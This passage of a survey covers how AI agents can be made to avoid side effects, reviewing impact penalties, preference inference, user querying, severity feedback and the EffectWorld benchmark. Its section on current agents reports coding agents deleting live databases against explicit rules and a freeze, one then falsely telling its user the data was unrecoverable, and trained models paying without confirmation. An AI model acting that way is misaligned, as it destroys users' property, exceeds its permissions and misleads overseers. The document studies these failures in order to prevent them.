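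The penalty also measures only what the agent can do. If a robot locks a medicine cabinet and keeps the key, it can still reach the medicine, but the cabinet's owner cannot. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this objection to attainable utility preservation and the future-task method, and prioritizes limiting harm to the people affected over the agent's own objective. In *Be Considerate* (2021), agents consider the future welfare and agency of others, and can give different individuals or groups different weights. This would deal with the locked cabinet, but someone has to decide whose abilities count and how much. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent penalized for gaining power can also build a second agent, outside its control, and let it gain power instead.

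A recent version of the method is less sensitive to the exact set of goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) calculates the penalty from the agent's beliefs about the world and averages it equally over the auxiliary goals. Its proofs about reversibility require a diverse set of goals, but not a particular one. However, the paper protects access to the off switch with a separate term that takes priority over the task, rather than relying on that average.

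### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues start from a reason for minding side effects: after the agent finishes its current task, people may want it to do something else in the same place. If it has broken the vase, it can't put flowers in it. In their future-task method, the agent imagines that the current task has ended, draws a possible next task at random and works out how well it could do it. Each possible task is to reach some goal state. The agent receives an extra reward of

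$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta\, D \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\big].$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next. $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps from the agent's actual state to the goal of task $i$, and $N_i(s')$ is the number of steps to that goal from the inaction baseline. $D$ is 1 once the current task is over and $1-\gamma$ before that.

The maximum stops the agent from earning extra reward by improving on the baseline. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a goal three steps from the baseline is worth 0.73. It is worth 0.35 if the agent's actions have put it ten steps away, nothing if they have made it unreachable, and still 0.73 if they have brought the agent within one step of it. A task that would have become impossible without the agent's intervention is worth nothing even if the agent keeps it possible, so the agent has no reason to take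 the sushi off the conveyor belt.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. These are the average numbers of side effects per attempt:

| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
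| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In the last two worlds, the agent had to collect coins, which disappeared permanently when collected, without getting the boxes stuck against walls. The future-task method worked because it distinguished losing a coin from losing both a coin and the use of a box. The neural network made the largest of these worlds manageable, but about a third of the side effects remained. It learned from goal states the agent happened to visit, which is another way some features can get more attention than others.

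The designer now chooses features by choosing $F$. Krakovna and colleagues made every state equally likely to be the next goal. In a world without chance events, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, including the preference for protecting whatever has the most possible positions. They suggested learning $F$ from human feedback instead.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* gives such a distribution a clearer meaning. Suppose that at each step there is a fixed chance $p$ that the designer will tell the agent what the real goal is. Until then, the best the agent can do is maximize

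$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)]$$

over time, with later steps discounted by an extra factor of $1-p$. Both averages cover all the goals the designer might turn out to have. The first term is the reward the agent expects from its current state, and the second is how well it could do from there once it knew the goal.

On this account, protecting a vase is worth more if the real goal is likely to involve it, and if the vase would matter a lot to that goal. Designers can therefore try to estimate what people will probably want next. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* acknowledges that the distribution of possible goals is hard to specify. Even a uniform distribution is an assumption about what people want, and a strange one, because it implies that a vase's owner is as likely to want the vase broken as whole.

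### Are the important variables a matter of values?

Arbital argues that no purely factual description can determine which variables an AI should avoid disturbing. An AI can use physics to predict how far an action will move some atoms, but physics doesn't determine whether it matters that the atoms belong to a person rather than a pebble. For the measure to pick out the variables people would pick, its designer has to include information about human values.

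Arbital suggests that "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that an AI could learn, even if "avoid bad effects" does not. But it is hard to find a core that gives the right answers. For example, when an AI paints cars pink, the owners are meant to notice. If the designer allows for this by exempting every consequence of the task, the exemption also covers paint made of self-replicating machines. The obvious difference is that people mind only the second consequence, but a measure that uses this difference depends on values again.

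Arbital describes a way to separate consequences the AI may cause from those it should avoid, without referring to values. The measure could allow the consequences that most ways of doing the task share. For example, most ways of painting a car lead people to notice the new colour, but very few lead to self-replicating machines. However, this would allow an AI shutting down a nuclear plant to release as much radioactivity as a typical shutdown does, when it should try to release as little as it can.

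Krakovna took a similar view on AXRP, crediting the point to Rohin Shah. The host, Daniel Filan, had asked her about an agent that deliberately causes a hurricane to hit an important city. Ordinary actions change the weather too, and he wondered what separates the two cases other than how much people care about the result.

This is a strong argument against a measure with no values in it, but a weaker one against a measure that needs only a little information about values. A designer who supplies a dozen sensible auxiliary goals makes value judgements, but does much less work than one who tries to list every possible harm.

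### Is a rough measure enough to prevent catastrophe?

Defenders of general measures can reply that they wanted to prevent catastrophes, not to rank vases and chairs, and a catastrophe damages almost everything. An asteroid that destroyed the Earth would be bad both for someone who wanted human flourishing and for someone who wanted paperclips. A measure could get many of its weights wrong and still give such an event an enormous penalty.

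For example, suppose a measure covers 1,000 features. A catastrophe would ruin 900 of them, and a clumsy robot would ruin 5. With equal weights, the penalties are 900 and 5. If the designer mistakenly gives the robot's five features 100 times too much weight, the catastrophe still has the larger penalty, 900 compared with 500.

The reply works only if a catastrophe affects most of the list. In the orbit example it does not, because the list measures mass, and the Earth outweighs all the people on it by more than ten trillion to one. Correcting a weight by a factor of a hundred would make no difference. Armstrong and Levinstein's varied list is safer, since it includes the Shanghai stock exchange, which would close if everyone were killed. But the list works in this case because they chose to include something that depends on people.

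The measure must also allow useful work. Curing cancer would reduce hospitals' income and increase the world's population. If a cure disturbed 600 of the 1,000 features, a penalty strong enough to stop a catastrophe that disturbed 500 could also stop the cure. Schimpf and Fluri make the related objection that relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task method don't distinguish good large effects from bad ones. They think an AI might one day need to have a large effect, for example to protect people from another AI. They offer arguments for this but no experiments.

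Armstrong and Levinstein note that a series of AIs might together have a large impact even if each had a small one. They suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but describe this as a patch for one problem that doesn't guarantee others won't arise.

The experiments so far provide little evidence about catastrophes, because the worst the agents in them could do was trap a box, bump into a simulated person or wipe out some green cells. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures remain limited to fairly simple settings because they require the agent to observe the full state of its environment. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied harmful actions by language-model agents when evaluating the agents rather than when training them.

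Arbital suggests a more modest use for a rough measure. The AI could list the effects of its plan from largest to smallest and ask its operators which of the large ones to avoid. The operators would supply the values, so the measure would only have to put the effects they care about near the top. Ranking effects by the mass displaced would not do this, because changes to the planets' orbits would rank far above killing everyone.

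## Can an agent learn which features people care about?

Under Arbital's suggestion, operators judge the effects of one plan at a time. They would have less to do if the agent could learn which features matter to them and set the weights accordingly. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers tried four kinds of evidence: how people have left their surroundings, their answers to questions, their reactions to what the agent does, and the goals that others nearby may want to pursue next.

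### The state people leave things in

A robot that enters a room full of unbroken vases already has some evidence about the people who live there. Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It describes each state $s$ by a list of features $f_i(s)$, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of them:

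$$r(s;\theta) = \sum_i \theta_i f_i(s).$$

The weights $\theta_i$ are what the robot wants to know. It looks at the state $s_0$ in which it starts work, considers every history that could have led there, and picks the weights that make $s_0$ most likely:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{h \,\to\, s_0} P(h \mid \theta).$$

Here $h$ is one possible history of what the person, called Alice, did before the robot arrived. The algorithm assumes that Alice chooses almost at random when her options are about equally good, and nearly always takes the best option when it is much better than the rest.

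Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which runs through a vase. If she didn't care about the vase, the chance of it surviving all ten trips would be $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. If she cared a great deal, it would almost certainly survive. An intact vase is therefore strong evidence that she cares. But a vase in a corner she never had reason to cross would be intact either way, so the robot can't learn from it whether she cares.

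The robot then adds the inferred reward to the reward for its own task. Shah and colleagues compared this with three other designs in small grid worlds:

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for any deviation | Relative reachability | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Toy train on a track | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples to harvest, no task stated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
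| Train needs batteries, task says so | Passes | Passes if penalty is weak | Passes if penalty is weak | Passes |
| Train needs batteries, task doesn't say so | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase that Alice never passed | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the second test, a train runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any deviation from the starting state broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. The robot with inferred weights put no weight on the train's position, which did not help explain the state of the room, and a negative weight on breaking the train.

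The battery tests show the advantage over a general penalty most clearly. The train stops after ten steps unless it gets a new battery, and both general penalties count using up a battery as a side effect. The robot that infers preferences saw a running train and one of two batteries missing, and inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, since that explained the missing one about equally well. This mistake did no harm in the test, but a robot with other jobs in the house might throw the spare batteries away.

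Shah and colleagues designed the last test to make the robot fail. The robot knew where Alice had started, and no sensible route from there passed the vase, so it gave the vase a weight near zero and walked through it. When they told the robot only that Alice could have started anywhere, some of the histories it considered passed the vase, and the robot walked around it. The robot did better with less information about Alice because it had more possible histories to compare.

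The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been in the room. It learns little if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to leave alone, but misjudges what she wants done. For example, if Alice has picked only two apples and the robot assumes she had 100 steps to do it, she will not seem to want apples.

It is harder to learn that people care about a feature when their actions haven't affected it. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People need it but didn't put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. They think this limitation matters little for household robots but may matter more for more capable systems. The method also assumes that one person with one set of preferences produced the state of the world. If a factory has polluted a river for years, the state of the water is evidence of what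 the factory's owners were willing to accept, but the people downstream may have been unable to change it.

A robot can learn from people's behavior that they care about a feature, even if they don't use it. If a family always walks around a grave in the garden, the robot can infer a weight for the grave without knowing why they avoid it. It would learn nothing, however, about a coral reef that the family treasures but has never been near.

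The original algorithm needed a programmer to write the list of features and a complete model of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed much of this work by training neural networks to describe states and to reconstruct the actions that probably came before them. The agent learned to reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of a simulated robot performing it. Needing less from the programmer makes the approach far more practical, but reproducing a skill doesn't show that an agent can work out what to leave alone.

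Armstrong proposed drawing on a wider range of evidence in a research plan called *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*. He objected that existing side-effect measures were too "syntactic", because they used a formula for distance from a baseline and did not distinguish good changes from bad ones. He suggested that an agent could learn this distinction from what usually happens in similar places. In the two conveyor-belt worlds, it would learn that people often eat the sushi they order and rarely put precious vases on dangerous belts.

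Armstrong planned to build many variations on these two worlds, some containing simulated humans who were getting on tolerably well, and have an agent learn which features normally stay the same and how they change together. This could help with the vase that Alice never passed, since the agent could learn from vases in other rooms. But what is usual isn't always good, and Armstrong expected the first agents to be far too conservative. He mentioned an AI surgeon that might hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level. The second stage was to make the agents less conservative without losing the protection. In a comment, one of Shah's team asked how the idea differed from inferring a reward from human behaviour and adding it to a stated goal, which the team had already done. Armstrong answered that their work was very relevant and that he wanted to see how far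 such approaches could go.

### Asking the user

A robot that can't tell whether Alice cares about a vase can ask her, but a house contains thousands of things to ask about. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes how an agent can choose a few useful questions.

They sort features into three groups. The agent may change a free feature, such as its own position, and must never change a locked one, such as a vase the user has told it not to knock over. All other features are unknown, and the agent treats them as locked until the user says it may change them. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, and slower ones involve moving boxes or opening a door.

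The robot first works out which answers could affect its plan. It starts by planning as if it may change every unknown feature, and finds a route that crosses the carpet. It then plans again as if it must leave the carpet undisturbed, and finds a route that moves a box and opens a door. It keeps adding restrictions on features from the plans it has found until it finds no new plans. The four resulting plans involve only the carpet, two boxes and one door, so the robot never needs to ask about the third box or the other door.

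If the user will answer only one query about at most $k$ features, the robot chooses the query whose worst case is least bad. Let $q$ be the set of features it asks about, $c$ the set that the user would really allow it to change, and $u(q,c)$ the value of the best safe plan once it has the answer. The maximum regret of $q$ is

$$\text{MR}(q) = \max_{q'}\,\max_{c}\,\big[u(q',c) - u(q,c)\big],$$

where $q'$ is any other query of the same size. The robot asks the $q$ with the smallest maximum regret. For example, suppose the route it knows to be safe takes 10 steps. Crossing the carpet would take 4 and moving a box would take 7, and it can ask about only one of them. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box is locked and the carpet is free. It then walks 10 steps when the other question would have got it there in 4, a regret of 6. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case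 is a locked carpet and a free box, a regret of 3. So it asks about the carpet.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 36 squares with 10 randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. It always found a query as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, in much less time. A simpler method that built up its query one plan at a time did about as well when the robot could ask about very few features, but fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four out of ten relevant ones. The trials tested only how well the methods chose questions, and no real users answered them.

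The answers in effect give a locked feature infinite weight and a free one zero weight, with nothing in between. The robot also chooses its questions by how many steps they might save, so it is no more likely to ask about a box of heirlooms than a box of old newspapers. This is safe because the robot leaves both alone until it hears otherwise, but it can't rank them. If every route changes something locked, it can't choose the least harmful one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by the same team, deals with part of this problem. Its robot tries to ask as few questions as possible before it either finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one.

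The user's permission can also depend on circumstances. The user may not mind an inside door standing open as long as the front door is shut, or may want every door closed again by the end of the job. Zhang and colleagues show that the robot can ask about such conditions, though this adds many more possible questions. They also suggest shortcuts, such as asking about only one box if the user feels the same way about all of them. A poor shortcut can make the robot slower but not less safe, because the robot still acts only on explicit permission.

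That guarantee covers only the features in the robot's model and the person it asks. Zhang and colleagues mention that an open door may let the cat escape, and that users may wrongly assume the robot knows how cats behave. If the model includes the door but not the cat, the user can give permission to open the door without realizing that neither of them has accounted for the cat. The method also doesn't consider other people who may be affected, such as a neighbour whose garden the cat enters.

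### Feedback on severity

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, point out that an agent will stop work if it proves that every plan has a forbidden side effect. Many users would rather have a slightly dirty rug than have the agent fail to deliver a box. Their agent therefore learns how bad each side effect is. It collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty in situations it has not encountered, and plans again with that penalty as a second objective.

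The agent first finds the best result it can achieve on its task. The user sets a slack, which is the most the agent may fall short of that result. Among the plans within the slack, the agent picks the one with the lowest side-effect penalty. For example, if the best route takes 20 steps and the slack is 3, the agent can choose any route of up to 23 steps. A slack is easier to set than a penalty strength because the user doesn't have to decide how many extra steps a clean rug is worth.

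When the harm is avoidable, the agent can calculate the slack itself. It plans once with all its actions and once with every harmful action removed, and takes the difference:

$$\delta = \big|V^*_{\text{all actions}} - V^*_{\text{harmless actions}}\big|.$$

The agent will use all the slack even for a tiny improvement, which Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge may be a bad trade. A more serious problem is that if the slack is 3 steps and the detour takes 4, the agent will cross the rug however valuable it is. They therefore limit the method to side effects that are unwelcome but not catastrophic.

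The experiments tested several kinds of feedback in two simulated settings. In the first, a robot pushed a box across floors where it could cause a mild side effect (a penalty of 5) or a severe one (a penalty of 10). In the second, a car could splash through puddles at high speed, a mild side effect unless a pedestrian was nearby. The agent could receive exact penalties for random actions, a yes or no for each action, corrections while it worked, or demonstrations of the job done properly.

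Corrections needed the fewest examples. Exact penalties and strict yes-or-no answers also cut the damage substantially after 500 examples. A lenient overseer objected only to severe effects, so the agent did not learn about mild ones. Demonstrations did not always help, because the agent learned nothing about situations the demonstrator never entered and treated every difference from the demonstration as harmful.

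Strict yes-or-no answers worked less well once the researchers made some damage unavoidable and set the slack at 15 per cent of the task's expected cost. This was because the answers didn't distinguish mild effects from severe ones, and the agent now had to choose between them. The result is direct evidence that weighting all harms equally makes an agent do worse when it can't avoid them all. Saisubramanian and colleagues also adapted the formula for penalizing deviations from a baseline to use learned severities. The adapted formula did poorly with severities learned from random queries, but with perfect severities it sometimes came close to the best possible result.

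The researchers chose the penalties of 5 and 10 themselves, so the tests measure how well an agent can recover existing weights, but not whether people can supply consistent ones. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic to expect a person to give exact penalties for random actions. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tries to reduce this burden by letting a robot choose which situations to ask about and what form of feedback to request. The robot asks for detailed feedback in a few critical states and for easier kinds elsewhere.

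Feedback doesn't help if the agent's description of its environment leaves out whatever caused the damage. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the type of floor from the box-pushing robot's description, it included only whether the robot was pushing a box. The robot then received a penalty for the same action on the rug but not on bare floor, and nothing in its description could explain the difference. The same problem occurred with the car when its description left out puddles and pedestrians.

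They propose letting people change the robot's surroundings instead. Someone who sees that the robot plans to cross the rug can roll it up, as long as the robot can still do its job. The person makes the change if the damage it would prevent outweighs the effort. The robot doesn't need to know that rugs exist, and this can work even when every route crosses the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite earlier user studies in which people were generally willing to make small changes like this. The approach still depends on someone noticing the problem and having control over the place, which is harder in a large shared environment like a river basin than in a living room.

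### The goals of others

To catch harms like the locked medicine cabinet, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, count a side effect by what it prevents others from doing. If another agent could have reached a goal before the plan and can't reach it afterwards, the plan has a goal side effect. Its total score is

$$\sum_{(G,i)\in H} w(G,i)\,\cdot\,\mathbb{1}\big[\text{agent } i \text{ can no longer reach } G\big],$$

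where $H$ is a list of goals and the agents who might pursue them, and the last factor is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The weight $w(G,i)$ can be the probability that agent $i$ will want goal $G$ next. It can also express how important the goal is, which lets the plan protect a freedom that nobody is expected to use.

In one test, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, a raccoon may want to reach a fountain, and neither can cross the oil. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean at most three squares, and if it picks them well, only one goal remains out of reach.

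Klassen and colleagues also tried a planner that made as few changes to the world as possible, with every change counting equally. Three of their 12 test problems show how differently the two ideas can turn out:

| Problem | Changes, ordinary plan | Changes, fewest-changes plan | Goals blocked, ordinary plan | Goals blocked, fewest-changes plan | Goals blocked, goal-preserving plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
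| Wildlife | 17 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Floor tiles | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Storage | 14 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the storage problem, making fewer changes was enough to protect everyone's goals. In the wildlife problem, it made no difference to the animals, and in the floor-tile problem, it blocked a goal that the careless plan had left achievable. Klassen and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on the details of each problem, but these cases show that making fewer changes can do more harm to others. Finding a plan that protected others' goals also took longer, at 38 seconds in the wildlife problem compared with half a second for an ordinary plan.

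*Be Considerate* brings a similar idea to reinforcement learning. The agent receives its own reward plus the reward it expects each other agent to collect later, multiplied by a "caring coefficient" for that agent. In one experiment, two agents each needed the only key to a factory. When the first agent's coefficient for the second was zero, the first agent left with the key. It scored −24 and the second agent scored −123, for a total of −147. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it when the coefficient was above 1/90, and the total rose to −58. Above a coefficient of 1, the first agent waited and let the second use the key first. This lowered the first agent's score by another 8 points and raised the second's by 8, so the total stayed at −58.

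A designer who raises the coefficient to make an agent do less damage can end up with one that restricts what other people can do. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path runs through Alice's garden. She loses 20 points whenever someone walks on her flowers. With a coefficient of 1 for Alice, the AI walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces Bob to take the long way too.

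Even when everyone has the same coefficient, the designer has to choose how to combine their interests. In a third example, several agents in turn want to play with a doll, and the AI can leave it anywhere. If the AI maximizes the average, it puts the doll near most of them. If it looks after whoever is worst off, it moves the doll towards the one furthest away. If it only avoids making anyone worse off than at the start, it leaves the doll where it is. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) suggest giving larger coefficients to those who are doing badly, or letting the members of a group vote on what the group values.

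These methods need someone to specify what others want and how much they want it. *Be Considerate* suggests observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but leaves open how to obtain realistic information. It also acknowledges the old philosophical problem that one person's rewards may be on a far larger scale than another's, and it is hard to know how to adjust for this. Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent protecting a list of goals might cause more disruption for anyone whose goals are not on the list. Their method also accounts only for what others can do immediately after the agent has acted, so it may miss harm to someone who arrives later.

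A score based on goals can count things people value but don't use, provided somebody lists the relevant goals. Suppose someone's goal is that a forest should exist. She can achieve it before the robot acts, by doing nothing, but not after the robot has cut the forest down, so the score counts the loss. *Be Considerate* also covers climate and waterways, but a river has no goals to infer, so a person would have to write them. More fundamentally, a numerical score may be unable to represent such values at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a long-running debate over the common assumption that a reward or utility function can represent what people prefer.

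### Side effects that agents cause together

Each method so far makes one agent responsible for avoiding damage, but several agents can together cause damage that none would cause alone. Suppose two warehouse robots each leave a box in a corridor. People could get past either box, but the two together block the fire exit. If each robot learns only from working alone, neither will learn that leaving a box there can be a problem.

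*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) starts with a penalty for the joint result and divides it among the robots. To find each robot's share, it compares what happened with what would have happened if that robot had acted differently. Each robot then plans again with its own share of the penalty. In the corridor, moving either box would clear the exit, so each robot could be blamed for the whole obstruction, and the method needs a rule for splitting the blame. Splitting the penalty fairly doesn't determine how bad a blocked fire exit is compared with a scratched floor, so someone has to set the joint penalty first.

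*The Helpful Agent Problem* showed that language-model agents can cause joint damage simply by cooperating, in this case by doing favours. A penalty reduced harmful favours, but someone first had to decide which favours were harmful.

### Language models as judges

A language model could fill some of the gaps in these methods. Its training text includes a great deal about vases, cats and fire exits, so it can estimate whether a vase matters even if Alice never passed it, without a hand-written list of features. It can also take into account the interests of people who weren't consulted, such as a neighbour.

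Researchers already use language models to grade how badly agents behave. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests 12 models and uses four leading models, one each from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google, to judge each run. Each judge reads all the agent's actions and the environment's responses, explains its reasoning, and gives a severity score from 0 to 5. The benchmark reports the average score and the share of runs that scored 3 or more.

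Using several judges reduces the influence of any one model's biases and shows how much the judges agree. But all four judges are also among the 12 models tested, and models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Agreement among the judges is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with the people affected by the damage.

The scores also depend on whether a violation was deliberate, so they can't be used directly as weights in a side-effect measure. Scores of 0 to 2 cover runs that were safe, negligent or corrected by the agent itself, while scores of 3 to 5 are for deliberate violations in pursuit of a result. An agent that carelessly deletes a family's photographs could therefore get a lower score than one that knowingly breaks a minor rule. That makes sense for a test of an agent's conduct, but to set weights, the judge would have to score the loss of the photographs separately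 from the agent's reasons for deleting them.

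## What do today's AI agents leave alone?

Many of the agents people now use for practical work run on language models. They act on files, accounts, messages and money instead of vases and boxes, and some have destroyed things nobody asked them to touch.

### Two deleted databases

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting the database, despite a rule against destructive or irreversible commands without the user's approval. Rental firms lost access to their bookings and customer records, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

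Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab explained that the agent had found an access token, which works like a stored password, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the user's account, far more than the task required. Anyone who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its request directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the data immediately and made the backups look unavailable too. Railway later recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes.

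Fortune (2025) reported a similar case from the previous July. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing an agent made by the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself.

Both owners got their data back. Whether a deletion could be reversed depended on how the agent deleted the data and on backups it may not have known about. This makes reversibility harder to judge than in a grid world, where a program can compute exactly which states can still be reached.

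Both companies then added safeguards instead of relying only on better instructions. Railway added the delay, and Replit separated test databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data and began building a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes protect the data even if the agent misjudges its value.

### Labels on tools

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are pieces of software with a name and a description. To call a tool that sends emails, for example, the agent writes out the tool's name, the recipient and the message. The Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider add labels that describe the tool's effects. A tool can be labelled read-only if it doesn't change anything, destructive if it may delete or overwrite something, and idempotent if repeating a call with the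 same details has no further effect. Cancelling an order is idempotent, but sending an email isn't, because the recipient gets a second copy.

These labels work as coarse weights. A designer can give read-only calls a weight of zero, ordinary changes a small weight, and destructive calls a weight so large that the agent must ask first. But the weight is assigned to the tool rather than to what it changes, so a tool that deletes files has the same label whether the file is a temporary download or the only copy of a novel.

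The protocol treats the labels as hints, so agents don't have to act on them. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do*, a census of 98,291 registered tools found that such labels were common but too coarse to describe what a call does.

### EffectWorld

Researchers at the Czech Technical University in Prague built EffectWorld to test whether small language models could learn to act on more precise labels. It simulates an office assistant with 18 tools for managing contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. A second set of 17 tools, for online shopping, appears only in testing. Every tool has one of four effect types, and each type comes with a rule:

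| Effect type | What a call does | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates a result without using stored data | Turning "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at stored data | Finding events, listing emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that the agent can correct later | Moving an event, adding an item to a cart | Read the data first |
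| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Deleting an event, sending an email, paying for an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

*Small agents should know what their tools do* classifies actions by their consequences, and its destructive type covers anything that removes data, reaches other people or moves money. Sending an email counts as destructive even though it deletes nothing, because the sender can't make the recipients forget what they have read. A penalty that counted changed records would score the email much like a new calendar entry, since the mailbox only gains a message.

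The four types describe what a call usually does, but the harm from a mistake depends on what the agent changes or deletes. Changing an order's delivery address counts as a write because the user can change it back, but a parcel that has already shipped may go to the wrong house. Deleting a reminder to buy milk counts as destructive, although the user could retype it in a few seconds.

Each tool also has a footprint, a list of the data it reads and changes. For example, the footprint of a call that moves event 17 includes event 17 and no other event. A program can use these declarations to check an agent's work without asking a person or another language model to judge it. The program starts with a fresh copy of the simulated office, repeats the agent's calls in order, and checks that the user confirmed every destructive call, that the agent read each item before changing it, and that the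 agent didn't repeat any write that has a further effect the second time.

Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel Thursday's meeting. The program passes the run if the agent looks up the meeting, proposes deleting it, gets a yes and then deletes it. It fails the run if the agent deletes the meeting without waiting for the yes, or if anything outside the task, such as Friday's meeting, has changed at the end. This last check is a simple side-effect measure with equal weights, because any single unwanted change fails the run.

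The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on examples of office tasks done correctly. Before training, it made 94 destructive calls without confirmation across 498 tasks, and it changed something unrelated in 10 per cent of the tasks. It asked for confirmation on about two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. After training, it broke none of the rules, and its success rate rose from 53 to 99 per cent.

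A harder set of 775 tasks added unfamiliar kinds of request. Success rose from 52 to 81 per cent, and violations fell from 0.15 to 0.003 per task. But when two events had the same title, the trained model deleted the wrong one in 12 of 29 cases. Since there were only about two violations in the whole set, most of these deletions must have followed the rules about asking and reading first. The simulated user confirms whatever the agent proposes. A real user might catch the mistake, but only if the proposal made clear which event the agent was about to delete.

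### Unfamiliar tools

The shopping tools tested whether the model had learned a general rule about destructive actions or a set of habits about particular office tools. Its purchases, cancellations and refunds all needed confirmation. The table gives results for 547 shopping tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed | Destructive calls without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74% | 7 |
| Trained on office tasks | 83% | 24 |
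| Also shown effect labels, with some tools renamed | 84% | 19 |
| Also trained to decline when no tool fits | 74% | 64 |
| Also trained to prefer correct actions to mistaken ones | 67% | 5 |

Training made the model better at shopping but less likely to ask before spending the user's money. An earlier version of the trained model made 37 unconfirmed calls. When told to buy an item, the trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks, and some paid again when the user objected to the wording of their answer. *Small agents should know what their tools do* concludes that the models had learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools.

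The first trained model never saw the effect labels, so the researchers added them to the tool descriptions. They also renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples so that the model couldn't rely on one set of names. These changes reduced unconfirmed calls only from 24 to 19, and the reduction in violations was not statistically significant. Training the model to decline impossible requests made the results much worse. The version that learned from pairs of correct and mistaken actions asked for confirmation most reliably, but completed fewer tasks than the untrained model.

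The same thing happened with three other small models. Before training they made one, two and two unconfirmed calls on the shopping tasks, and afterwards they made 45, 6 and 39. Some of them had barely used the tools before training, so part of the increase may come from using them more. That explanation works less well for Qwen3-4B, which completed 74 per cent of the tasks even before training.

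These models are far weaker than frontier models, so the results don't show how often a frontier agent would pay without asking. They do show that a perfect score with familiar tools can be misleading. Training on correct examples from a different setting removed some of the untrained model's caution about purchases, which was worth keeping.

Larger models also have problems with tool effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites a 2026 experiment in which frontier agents repeated an action in 56 to 74 per cent of runs where the first attempt was still being processed or the request had arrived twice. Attaching a unique key to each request, which lets the system recognise duplicates, reduced the rate from 28 to 4 per cent.

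AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents write programs to operate nine simulated applications. Automatic tests compare the final databases with what the task required and catch unintended changes. In ClawsBench, a benchmark that simulates email, calendar and document services, agents took unsafe actions in 7 to 33 per cent of runs even with all the supporting software in place.

### When something goes wrong

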